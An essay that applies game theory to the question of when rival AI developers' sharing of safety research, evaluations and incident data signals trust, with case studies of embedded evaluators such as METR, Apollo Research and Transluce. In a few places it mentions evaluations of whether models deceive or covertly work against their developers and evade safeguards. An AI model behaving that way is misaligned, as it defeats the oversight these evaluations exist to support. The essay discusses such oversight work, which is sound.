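# Information sharing as a costly signal of cooperative intent among rival AI developers

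## What do rival AI developers share, and when does sharing say something about intent?

Frontier developers are the companies and state programmes building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and states also compete for military advantage. They also share safety research, results of tests for dangerous abilities, and accounts of things that went wrong. A recipient can use this information to build safer systems, and can also treat the act of sharing as evidence about the sender, particularly about whether it would keep its side of an arrangement in which everyone takes more care.

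Being careful takes time and money. A developer that tests a model for three extra months while its rivals release theirs may fall behind, so each developer would take more care if it could rely on the others to do the same. But none can see the others' intentions. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said in September 2026 that AI development should slow down. An Oxford scholar told the reporters that the necessary coordination was "highly unrealistic". Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised their argument that cautious laboratories fall behind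 without shared rules. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models that September "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman did not name anyone to check compliance or any penalty for breaking the rules.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the November 2024 US election, the policy researcher Miles Brundage expected this kind of distrust to lead companies and armed forces to cut corners on safety for fear of being outcompeted. Good evidence about rivals would relieve that pressure, since "it's easier to play it safe when you know others are doing so". But he cautioned that the evidence itself may compromise the sender's security, privacy or intellectual property.

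### What the sender gives up

How much a developer gives up by sharing information depends on what it shares. Safety research covers methods for making a model behave as its developers intend and for detecting when it does not. A developer that shares this research mainly loses lead time, the months a rival would have needed to work out the method. A method that makes a model more reliable also tends to make it a better product, and ideas, datasets and code can be hard to separate from a company's commercial plans. Sharing safety research usually leaves the company's reputation unharmed or improves it, because a good safety paper reflects well on the company that publishes it.

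Evaluation results are measurements of what a model can do or tends to do. In one example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, novices attempt a core sequence of steps in a simulated biological attack with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. A bad result can embarrass the developer and help a thief identify which model is worth stealing. Rivals may learn how fast the developer is moving even from a neutral result. When the independent evaluator METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers" (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A warning about danger may also speed up rivals (*When Safety Warnings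 Accelerate Rivals*, 2026).

Incident data are records of security breaches, near misses, and harmful or unexpected behaviour by AI systems. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) calls for common protocols for reporting them. Incident records seldom contain much that would help a rival build a stronger model, so a developer that shares them loses little lead time. The reputational and legal risks are larger. Customers, regulators and plaintiffs can use an incident report as a written admission, and attackers can use it as a guide if the developer has not yet fixed the vulnerability.

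The sender's risk also depends on who receives the information. Sharing with a single rival lets the sender control who learns what and avoid public embarrassment, but it gives the material to the party best able to use it against the sender, and private dealings between competitors raise antitrust questions. It also shows outsiders nothing about the sender. Sharing with a closed group benefits more recipients but makes a leak more likely. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, giving a small number of research partners access while it released the model to the public in stages because of safety and security concerns.

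When a developer publishes information, it reaches everyone, including attackers, courts and rivals who share nothing in return, and the developer cannot take it back. Publishing also lets many people see what the developer has shared. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the public three internal figures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

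A disclosure made to a rival can also serve as advertising, because other audiences can read it. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the reply as a response in kind and says, "Labs rarely share this kind of data." Customers, regulators and prospective shareholders could also read the reply, and both companies had been heading for stock-market listings.

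### Useful information and informative acts

A developer may share information because it is useful to the recipient, or because sharing it will change what others believe about the developer, and either reason can apply without the other. An anonymous warning about a flaw in widely used training software is useful to everyone who reads it but doesn't change what they believe about the sender. A company that lets a rival's engineers look through its monitoring records may teach them no new techniques, yet still give them reason to believe that it monitors its models.

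A signal is an observable act from which others infer the sender's private type, so sharing information is signalling only insofar as others draw that inference from it. The type is trustworthy if the sender prefers mutual cooperation, or exploitative if it prefers to take advantage of a rival that cooperates. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock applied this vocabulary to AI developers in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which uses "beneficence signalling" for anything a developer does that conveys to its rivals, its customers, regulators or society at large that its products and its methods do good.

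Rosenstock's definition of a signal includes acts that nobody meant as messages, such as Anthropic's redactions. Observers learned something from the redactions whether or not the company wanted them to, but the motive is ambiguous. A developer worried about a race would withhold information that could speed up its rivals, and so would one guarding its lead. Rosenstock also points out that companies can mislead without saying anything false, by reporting a product's good score on one metric and omitting its poor score on a related one. She argues that statements of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them later behave differently from companies that don't.

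### The game between two developers

How much evidence a developer needs before it cooperates depends on what it stands to win and lose. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, provides a framework for working this out. It argues that competition can push companies to invest less in safety than they would like. This makes responsible development a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. The paper defines cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, so companies can cooperate while still competing over everything else.

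Askell and colleagues used letters rather than numbers for the payoffs in their framework, so the numbers in the table below are illustrative. The table applies the framework to two developers that have agreed to take care and to tell each other honestly about it. Defection here means withholding, distorting or misusing information while still receiving what the other side shares.

| Outcome for the developer | Trustworthy type | Exploitative type |
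|---|---:|---:|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| It defects and its rival cooperates | 3 | 6 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| It cooperates and its rival defects | −1 | −1 |

The types differ in one payoff. A trustworthy developer gets 3 from exploiting a cooperating rival, less than the 4 it would get from cooperating. It therefore does best to cooperate if its rival cooperates and to defect if its rival defects, since defecting then gets it 1 rather than −1. Game theorists call the game between two such developers a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation is stable once both developers expect it, but so is mutual defection.

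An exploitative developer does better by defecting whatever its rival does. It gets 6 instead of 4 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of −1 if the rival defects. Two exploitative developers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where both defect and get 1, although each would get 4 if both cooperated. Askell and colleagues note that the stag hunt is easier to solve, because any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but the reverse isn't always true.

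Writers on AI disagree about which of these games developers are playing. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the pessimistic model, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, rejects it. *The Selfish Moratorium* presents an analysis by Roussel and colleagues in which racing towards superintelligence is not always a country's dominant strategy, and self-interest can favour a moratorium under specific conditions. Much of the disagreement is about the payoff for exploiting a cautious rival, which is the entry where the types differ. If a careless winner would probably suffer in the resulting catastrophe too, that payoff is less than 4 and the game is a stag hunt. If the winner expects to keep the prize and escape the harm, the payoff is more than 4.

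Market size may affect whether developers race as much as their character does. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. If that is right, a company that was sincerely cautious in a small market could act quite differently in a large one, and earlier evidence about its intentions would become outdated.

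Signalling can help only when developers are unsure which type of rival they face. If everyone knew that every developer was exploitative, better information would just confirm that all of them should defect, and cooperation would need different payoffs or repeated dealings.

### The trust threshold

Suppose a trustworthy developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is also trustworthy and will cooperate, and a probability 1 − *p* that the rival is exploitative and will defect. Cooperating pays 4 in the good case and −1 in the bad one. Defecting pays 3 and 1. Cooperation is worthwhile if

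4*p* − (1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p* + (1 − *p*).

The left side simplifies to 5*p* − 1 and the right side to 2*p* + 1, so the condition is 3*p* ≥ 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3. This is the trust threshold, and cooperating makes sense only if the other side is at least this likely to be trustworthy. If a developer gives its rival a 50% chance of being trustworthy, cooperation is worth 1.5 to it and defection 2. Two trustworthy developers who each see the other this way will both defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer mutual cooperation, which would give them 4 each.

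Askell and colleagues drew five factors from the general form of this inequality. High trust means a high *p*. Shared upside means a large gain from mutual cooperation, low exposure means a small loss from cooperating alone, low advantage means a small gain from exploiting a cooperator, and shared downside means that mutual defection is bad for both. In the example, changing any one of these four payoffs by one point (4 to 5, −1 to 0, 3 to 2, or 1 to 0) lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

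Useful information can therefore lower the threshold by changing the payoffs, while an informative act raises *p*. A shared safety technique, for instance, might reduce what a cautious developer loses if its rival turns out to be reckless. One disclosure can both change the payoffs and raise *p*, but it can also do harm. Askell and colleagues observe that a close race makes cooperation harder because it raises the value of defecting. If a disclosure helps the recipient catch up, and this raises the trustworthy developer's payoff from exploiting its rival from 3 to 3.5, the threshold rises from 2/3 to 0.8.

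The model is deliberately simple, and the paper lists what it leaves out. Cooperation comes in degrees, a company can underinvest in safety without meaning to, and rivals may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement. The model also has only one round, which makes it more pessimistic than real life, where developers meet again and can respond to good or bad conduct.

### How far an act should move a rival's belief

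Bayes' rule gives the revised probability after a piece of evidence. Take a rival with even odds of being trustworthy, and an act of sharing that 80% of trustworthy developers and 20% of exploitative ones would perform. Once the rival has performed it, the probability that the rival is trustworthy is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

That is above the threshold of 2/3, so cooperation is now worth more to the observer (3) than defection (2.6). If the rival had the chance to share and declined, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.2, so not sharing is also evidence of intent.

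Now suppose that 80% of both types would share. Then *p* stays at 0.5, as it would if the common figure were 20% or 100%. In this case, which game theorists call pooling, the types behave alike and observers cannot tell them apart. In the opposite case, separation, only trustworthy developers share, so a single instance shows that a developer is trustworthy. How generous the act looks, or how much good the information does, affects *p* only if it changes the ratio between the two frequencies. A brilliant safety paper that every company would publish to help with recruitment teaches readers about safety but gives them no evidence of whether the company is trustworthy.

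The observer's initial trust in the rival also matters. If the observer gives the rival only a 20% chance of being trustworthy, the 80-to-20 act raises that to 50%, which is still below the threshold. The observer must start at 1/3 or higher for this act to be enough. States or companies with a long record of bad faith between them will need stronger evidence than friendly competitors do, or more of it.

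Persuading one side is also not enough. A trustworthy rival will cooperate only if it also trusts the observer, so *p* can stay low even when the observer is sure of the rival's good character. This is why Askell and colleagues describe trust as subject to virtuous and vicious cycles. An answer in kind like Kaplan's can help build trust on both sides, which an unanswered disclosure does not do.

Nobody has measured how often trustworthy and exploitative AI developers share, and a developer's type can't be observed directly. The figures of 80 and 20 therefore have to come from reasoning about what each type would lose by sharing and what it would gain if others believed the signal. An exploitative developer that is believed gets 6 instead of 1 in this game, so signalling theorists look for acts that it would lose too much by imitating. Rosenstock considers cost together with fakeability, the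 ease of sending a signal without having the quality it stands for. In her examples, a gazelle must be agile to leap high in front of a predator, but harmless frogs can have the same colours as poisonous ones, and some do.

Rosenstock called for race models to include such signals, which she described as a natural addition to the framework of Askell and colleagues. She objected to a model of technology races that treated shared knowledge as a single quantity, because different pieces of knowledge reveal different things about their owner. Her paper proposes a research programme and does not solve a model of AI developers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) solves four games in which a country tries to show that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against another. The games model reassurance, whereas an older family of models deals with resolve, in which a state signals that it will fight.

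Rosenstock also warned that a signal loses its meaning once others reward it. If regulators, customers and rivals begin to favour companies that share, a larger proportion of exploitative developers will share too. In the example above, sharing is no longer sufficient once more than 40% of exploitative developers do it. The revised probability is exactly 2/3 at 40% and about 0.57 at 60%.

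## Why are promises weak evidence, and what does checkable evidence add?

A developer that wants its rivals to trust it can promise to cooperate. Economists call such a promise cheap talk, because the developer gives up nothing by making it and its rivals cannot check it. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that such a promise can be worthless even in a stag hunt, where both sides would gain by keeping it.

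A promise to cooperate is weak evidence because, under the payoffs in the table above, a developer wants its rival to cooperate whatever its own plans are. A trustworthy developer that means to keep its word gets 4 if the rival cooperates and −1 if it defects. A trustworthy developer that has lost faith in its rival and privately decided to defect gets 3 or 1. An exploitative developer gets 6 from a rival that believes it and 1 from a rival that doesn't. All three therefore make the same promise, and the rival learns nothing from it about the developer's plans or type.

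A trustworthy developer's promise would be stronger evidence of its plans if a developer got 0 instead of 3 for defecting against a cooperator. A developer that planned to defect would then prefer its rival to defect too, so it would have no reason to promise to cooperate. AI developers are rarely in that position, because a careless developer usually gains when its rivals proceed slowly.

### When talk can still help

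Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin replied to Aumann in *Cheap Talk* (1996), where they distinguished two properties of promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A trustworthy developer's promise to cooperate is self-committing, because if its rival cooperates, the developer gets 4 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. The promise isn't self-signalling, for the reason Aumann gave. Farrell and Rabin accepted the force of his argument but still expected talk to help people reach the better outcome of a stag hunt.

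The timing of a message seems to matter. Aumann's speaker has already decided what to do, but many people speak before they decide. Gary Charness compared the two orders in a laboratory experiment (*Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000). Pairs usually reached the cooperative outcome when the sender wrote a message before choosing an action, and did so much less often when the sender chose first.

Talk can therefore help two developers that already think well of each other. Suppose one of them gives its rival an 80% chance of being trustworthy, but fears that even a trustworthy rival would lose its nerve and defect a quarter of the time. The chance that the rival cooperates is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is below the trust threshold of 2/3. If assurances convince both sides that a trustworthy partner will cooperate, the chance rises to 0.8 and cooperation becomes worthwhile. But if the developer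 gives its rival only a 50% chance of being trustworthy, assurances cannot raise the chance of cooperation above 0.5, which is still below the threshold.

The September 2026 calls for a slowdown by the heads of three companies fit this pattern. They could reassure developers that already trusted one another, but an exploitative developer would also have had good reason to join in. A public pledge may be stronger evidence if breaking it would damage the speaker's reputation. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats this reputational risk as a form of tying hands.

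### How much a biased warning can convey

Developers also tell one another about hazards. A rival may accept that a hazard exists but suspect the sender of exaggerating it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information a sender can convey in such cases.

Suppose a developer discovers a hazard and measures its severity on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Its rivals cannot see the measurement. They choose how strongly to react, on the same scale, and want their reaction to match the severity. The developer wants them to react 0.1 more strongly, perhaps because it would profit if they slowed down, or because it worries more than they do. The rivals know about this bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual reaction and the one it wants.

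If the rivals took reports at face value, a developer that had measured 0.5 would report 0.6. Rivals who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would report 0.7, and so on. The rivals therefore can't rely on exact reports, though vague ones can still be credible. For example, the developer might say only "minor" or "serious", with the rivals taking "minor" to mean a severity below 0.3 and "serious" to mean one above it. They would then respond as if the severity were at the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "serious".

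A developer that has measured exactly 0.3 wants a reaction of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. A developer that has measured 0.2 wants a reaction of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "minor". One that has measured 0.4 wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "serious". No developer gains by using the wrong word, so its rivals can believe whichever word it uses.

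A third word does not fit on the scale. The developer will be honest at every boundary only if each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 for a bias of 0.1. Two ranges can meet this condition, with widths of 0.3 and 0.7 that add up to the scale's full length of 1. Three ranges would need widths greater than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. Three ranges do fit if the bias is 0.05. If the bias is 0.25, the second range would have to be wider than the first by 1, which leaves no room for the first, so no message is informative at that bias or a larger one.

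The alarming word is vaguer because it covers 70% of the scale. If the developer wanted a weaker reaction than its audience did, as it might when reporting to a regulator, the split would move to 0.7 and the reassuring word would become the vaguer one. Either way, an audience can learn something about the hazard from a developer it doesn't fully trust, if their interests are similar enough. But it can't learn from these two words whether the developer would exploit a rival that slowed down in response.

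### When silence is bad news

A developer can offer more than a promise through verifiable disclosure, which means sharing evidence that the sender may withhold but cannot fake, such as records of tests that an outsider can rerun. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions every sender except the very worst discloses voluntarily.

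Suppose the evidence shows how well a developer's safeguards work, on a scale from 0 to 1, again with every value equally likely. Each developer wants observers to rate it as highly as possible. If all developers stayed silent, observers would rate each of them at the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. Observers would then know that the silent developers were all below 0.5 and would rate them at 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now disclose, and the rating for silence would fall to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until every developer had disclosed except perhaps one at 0, which would gain nothing by doing so.

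The unravelling argument implies that a rival can treat any missing safety result as a bad one, but it assumes that disclosure is free, that everyone knows the developer has the evidence, and that observers draw the right conclusion from silence. At least the first two assumptions are often false for AI developers.

Boyan Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. Let it cost 0.2. A developer at the borderline quality *t* gets *t* − 0.2 by disclosing. If everyone below *t* stays silent, observers rate a silent developer at the average of that group, *t*/2. The borderline developer is indifferent when

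*t* − 0.2 = *t*/2,

which gives *t* = 0.4. Developers above 0.4 disclose and the other 40% stay silent. Observers rate all the silent ones at 0.2, which is unfair to a developer at 0.35 and generous to one at 0.05. The developer at 0.35 still prefers silence, because disclosing would leave it with only 0.15. The borderline is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 0.5 or more nobody discloses.

Much of what an AI developer gives up by sharing evidence is lead time, and a cautious developer may also withhold evidence for fear that rivals would speed up on seeing it. A company may give up little by publishing the results of a standard test for dangerous abilities, but a great deal by publishing evidence about how it trains its models. A rival should therefore be much more suspicious of silence about the standard test than of silence about training.

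Ronald Dye relaxed the other condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some developers may have no evidence, those with bad evidence can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Suppose that disclosure is free but one developer in five has run no test. Any developer whose test shows quality below about 0.31 then stays silent. If half have run no test, that threshold rises to about 0.41. A developer can no longer pass as untested once outsiders know it has run the test, which is one reason to announce a test before running it.

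### True statements that mislead

Rosenstock's point that companies can mislead without saying anything false applies to checkable evidence too, because a developer can choose what to test. If it runs four independent tests, each equally likely to give any score from 0 to 1, its best score will average 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a single test. A reader who sees only the best score and thinks the developer ran one test will be far too impressed. Brundage gives the example of a laboratory that deceptively chooses which model to show outside auditors, and proposes paying whistleblowers who expose such false claims.

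Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer refused a test to hide a bad result. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A developer would decline if it expected a bad result, but it might also decline because of timing, security or the terms of access. The refusal is therefore evidence of a problem only to the extent that developers with something to hide are more likely to refuse than those without.

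A developer can also choose how to report a result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up of its research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of 2. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

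The public wording was true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 as easily as 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who had read only the public version could not have raised this objection as confidently.

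### Letting evaluators inside

METR could make that comparison because Anthropic gave it access. Brundage suggested such an arrangement in 2024, in which neutral auditors would attest that a claim is true without publishing all the evidence behind it. The developer gives up fewer secrets than by publishing, so its cost of disclosure falls. In the example above, lowering that cost from 0.2 to 0.05 would shrink the silent group from 40% of developers to 10%.

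Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the terms on 15 October. METR would get "employee-like access" and publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic has no veto over the reports but can require narrow redactions. The company said it does not publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It also said that an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received Anthropic equipment and workspace.

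METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research three weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, were at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

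Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a lot. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

In September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded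 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise describes its access as not comparable to an employee's.

The four organisations have different jobs. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It is to set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire is to analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compared to contract work. Transluce is to examine whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Apollo is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

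The table compares the terms of three of these assessments.

| Assessment | Access | What the company may keep out of the report | What the evaluator may say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, research acceleration | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Any non-public information | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
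| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; anything learned from staff that OpenAI will not attest to and Apollo cannot establish independently | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions |

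The right to report refusals addresses Dye's problem. A developer can no longer hide a bad result behind the possibility that nobody looked, because readers will know that an evaluator asked to look and the company declined. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a different gap, because a company's strongest systems may be internal, and a rival worried about a race would most want to know about those. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but rivals won't see them.

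AI safety researchers quickly criticised the OpenAI programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance.

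By early December Apollo was in open dispute with OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outsiders could not settle who was right, but they knew about the disagreement while the pilot was still under way. If Apollo later reports that it found no problem, they will know to ask how much it could examine.

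### What a rival can infer from a redacted report

A rival that trusts METR's competence and honesty can take the main conclusion of its assessment of Anthropic seriously without seeing the evidence. The rival is then relying on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's word, but METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. The published numbers are also uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's benchmark-based estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, but that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

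Some readers drew inferences from the gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR as implying that it could publish only part of its case and that the full case was stronger. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This is a reasonable guess, since METR reached its conclusions after seeing all the evidence, but readers still don't know what the unpublished evidence was or how strong it was.

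The redactions show that Anthropic has something it thinks its rivals could use. They reveal much less about its intentions, since it could have made them either because it feared a race or because it wanted to keep a lead.

A change of audience can help distinguish between the explanations. In late November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same heading, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He wrote that the company's reasoning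 reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

His second request is the better test. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, so giving it a confidential copy should reduce Anthropic's lead time much less than publication would. If protecting lead time were the company's only motive, it should be more willing to share on those terms. A second refusal would be stronger evidence against the company than the first, but not conclusive, because a committee can leak and one confidential disclosure encourages requests from other legislatures.

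The subject of a report also affects what its publication shows. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before alarms people who fear a loss of control, but it may attract investors. A company can therefore welcome such a finding whether or not it intends to cooperate. Letting an evaluator publish that a safeguard had failed, or that the company had broken its own rules, would be harder to explain as promotion.

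### What a rival can infer from access itself

Giving an evaluator access is informative only if an exploitative developer would be less willing to do it. That seems likely if the evaluator can look anywhere, because such a developer probably has more to hide. It becomes doubtful if the developer chooses what the evaluator sees, since even a reckless company has some well-run projects. The selection rule therefore matters. OpenAI offered METR its largest reinforcement learning run, which left the company less freedom to pick a flattering case than an offer of "selected" models would have. But OpenAI still decided which kind of training METR would study.

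Giving evaluators access is weaker evidence of good intent when it is expected. In September 2026 the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. After that, a company that admitted evaluators was partly doing what it had already promised, and one that refused would have stood out. An exploitative developer would also want to avoid standing out, so it too had a reason to grant access. METR's staff had started work at Anthropic in August, when a refusal would have attracted less notice. Since the accord, companies still differ in the terms they set, such as how much an evaluator can examine and what it may publish.

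Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the staff and independence to check Anthropic, citing METR's own acknowledgement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also argued that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Banks have no such power over the supervisors that regulators place inside them, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. An evaluator that fears losing access may soften its findings, and a rival that suspects this should discount a favourable report.

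METR's record offers some reassurance on that point. A review by METR (2026) in May found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and the evaluators expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic later gave METR more access. METR has also given both clean and critical accounts of what companies withheld, so a rival can learn something from which kind it gives. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to its evaluators' conclusions. However, all these cases date from a single year, and none shows what a company would do if an evaluator's finding threatened to stop the release of its most valuable model.

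## What kind of cost makes sharing a credible sign of good intent?

Any company would lose money by letting an evaluator publish a finding that delayed its most valuable model. But a rival couldn't conclude from the expense alone that the company was trustworthy, because an exploitative company might spend just as much to be believed. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal must also cost less for those who have the quality it is meant to show.

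Employers in Spence's model can see how long an applicant studied but not how productive the applicant is. Suppose they pay 2 to people they believe are productive and 1 to everyone else, and that the effort of a year's study is equivalent to losing 0.5 in wages for a productive person and 1 for an unproductive person. If employers reserve the higher wage for people with a year and a half of study, the extra 1 in wages outweighs the effort for a productive person (0.75) but not for an unproductive one (1.5). Employers can then rely on the diploma as a sign of productivity even if the studying taught its holder nothing useful.

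The diploma works because it is easier to earn for the people it is supposed to identify. Anything that makes a signal easy for everyone to produce can spoil it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, points out that generative AI makes it much easier to produce the material evaluators use to judge candidates. Long, well-written safety documents have probably lost some of their value as evidence for the same reason, since a company no longer needs many people who understand the risks to write them.

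### Why expense is not enough

Both of Spence's applicants gain 1 from being believed. In the game between two AI developers, an exploitative sender gains more from being trusted than a trustworthy one does. Suppose everyone knows that the rival is trustworthy, but the rival will cooperate only if the sender convinces it that the sender has good intentions. A sender that fails gets 1, because both sides then defect. A trustworthy sender that succeeds gets 4, a gain of 4 − 1 = 3. An exploitative sender that succeeds gets 6, a gain of 6 − 1 = 5.

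If a signal costs both types the same, the exploitative sender will therefore accept any cost that the trustworthy one will. At a cost of 2, both send it and the rival learns nothing. At a cost of 4, the trustworthy sender stays out because sending would leave it with 0 instead of 1. The exploitative sender still comes out ahead with 2, so a very costly signal can indicate bad intent.

A modest difference in cost doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the trustworthy type stands to gain 3 and the exploitative type 5, and each technical report a developer shares costs the trustworthy type 1 and the exploitative type 1.5. The trustworthy type will share at most three reports. The exploitative type can match them, because three reports cost it only 4.5. If each report cost the exploitative type 2, three would cost it 6, which is more than it stands to gain, and it would give up.

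The dividing line is a ratio of 5 to 3, equal to the ratio of the two gains. In this game, Spence's condition is that the signal's cost, relative to the gain from being trusted, must be lower for the trustworthy sender than for the other type.

### Giving away a weapon

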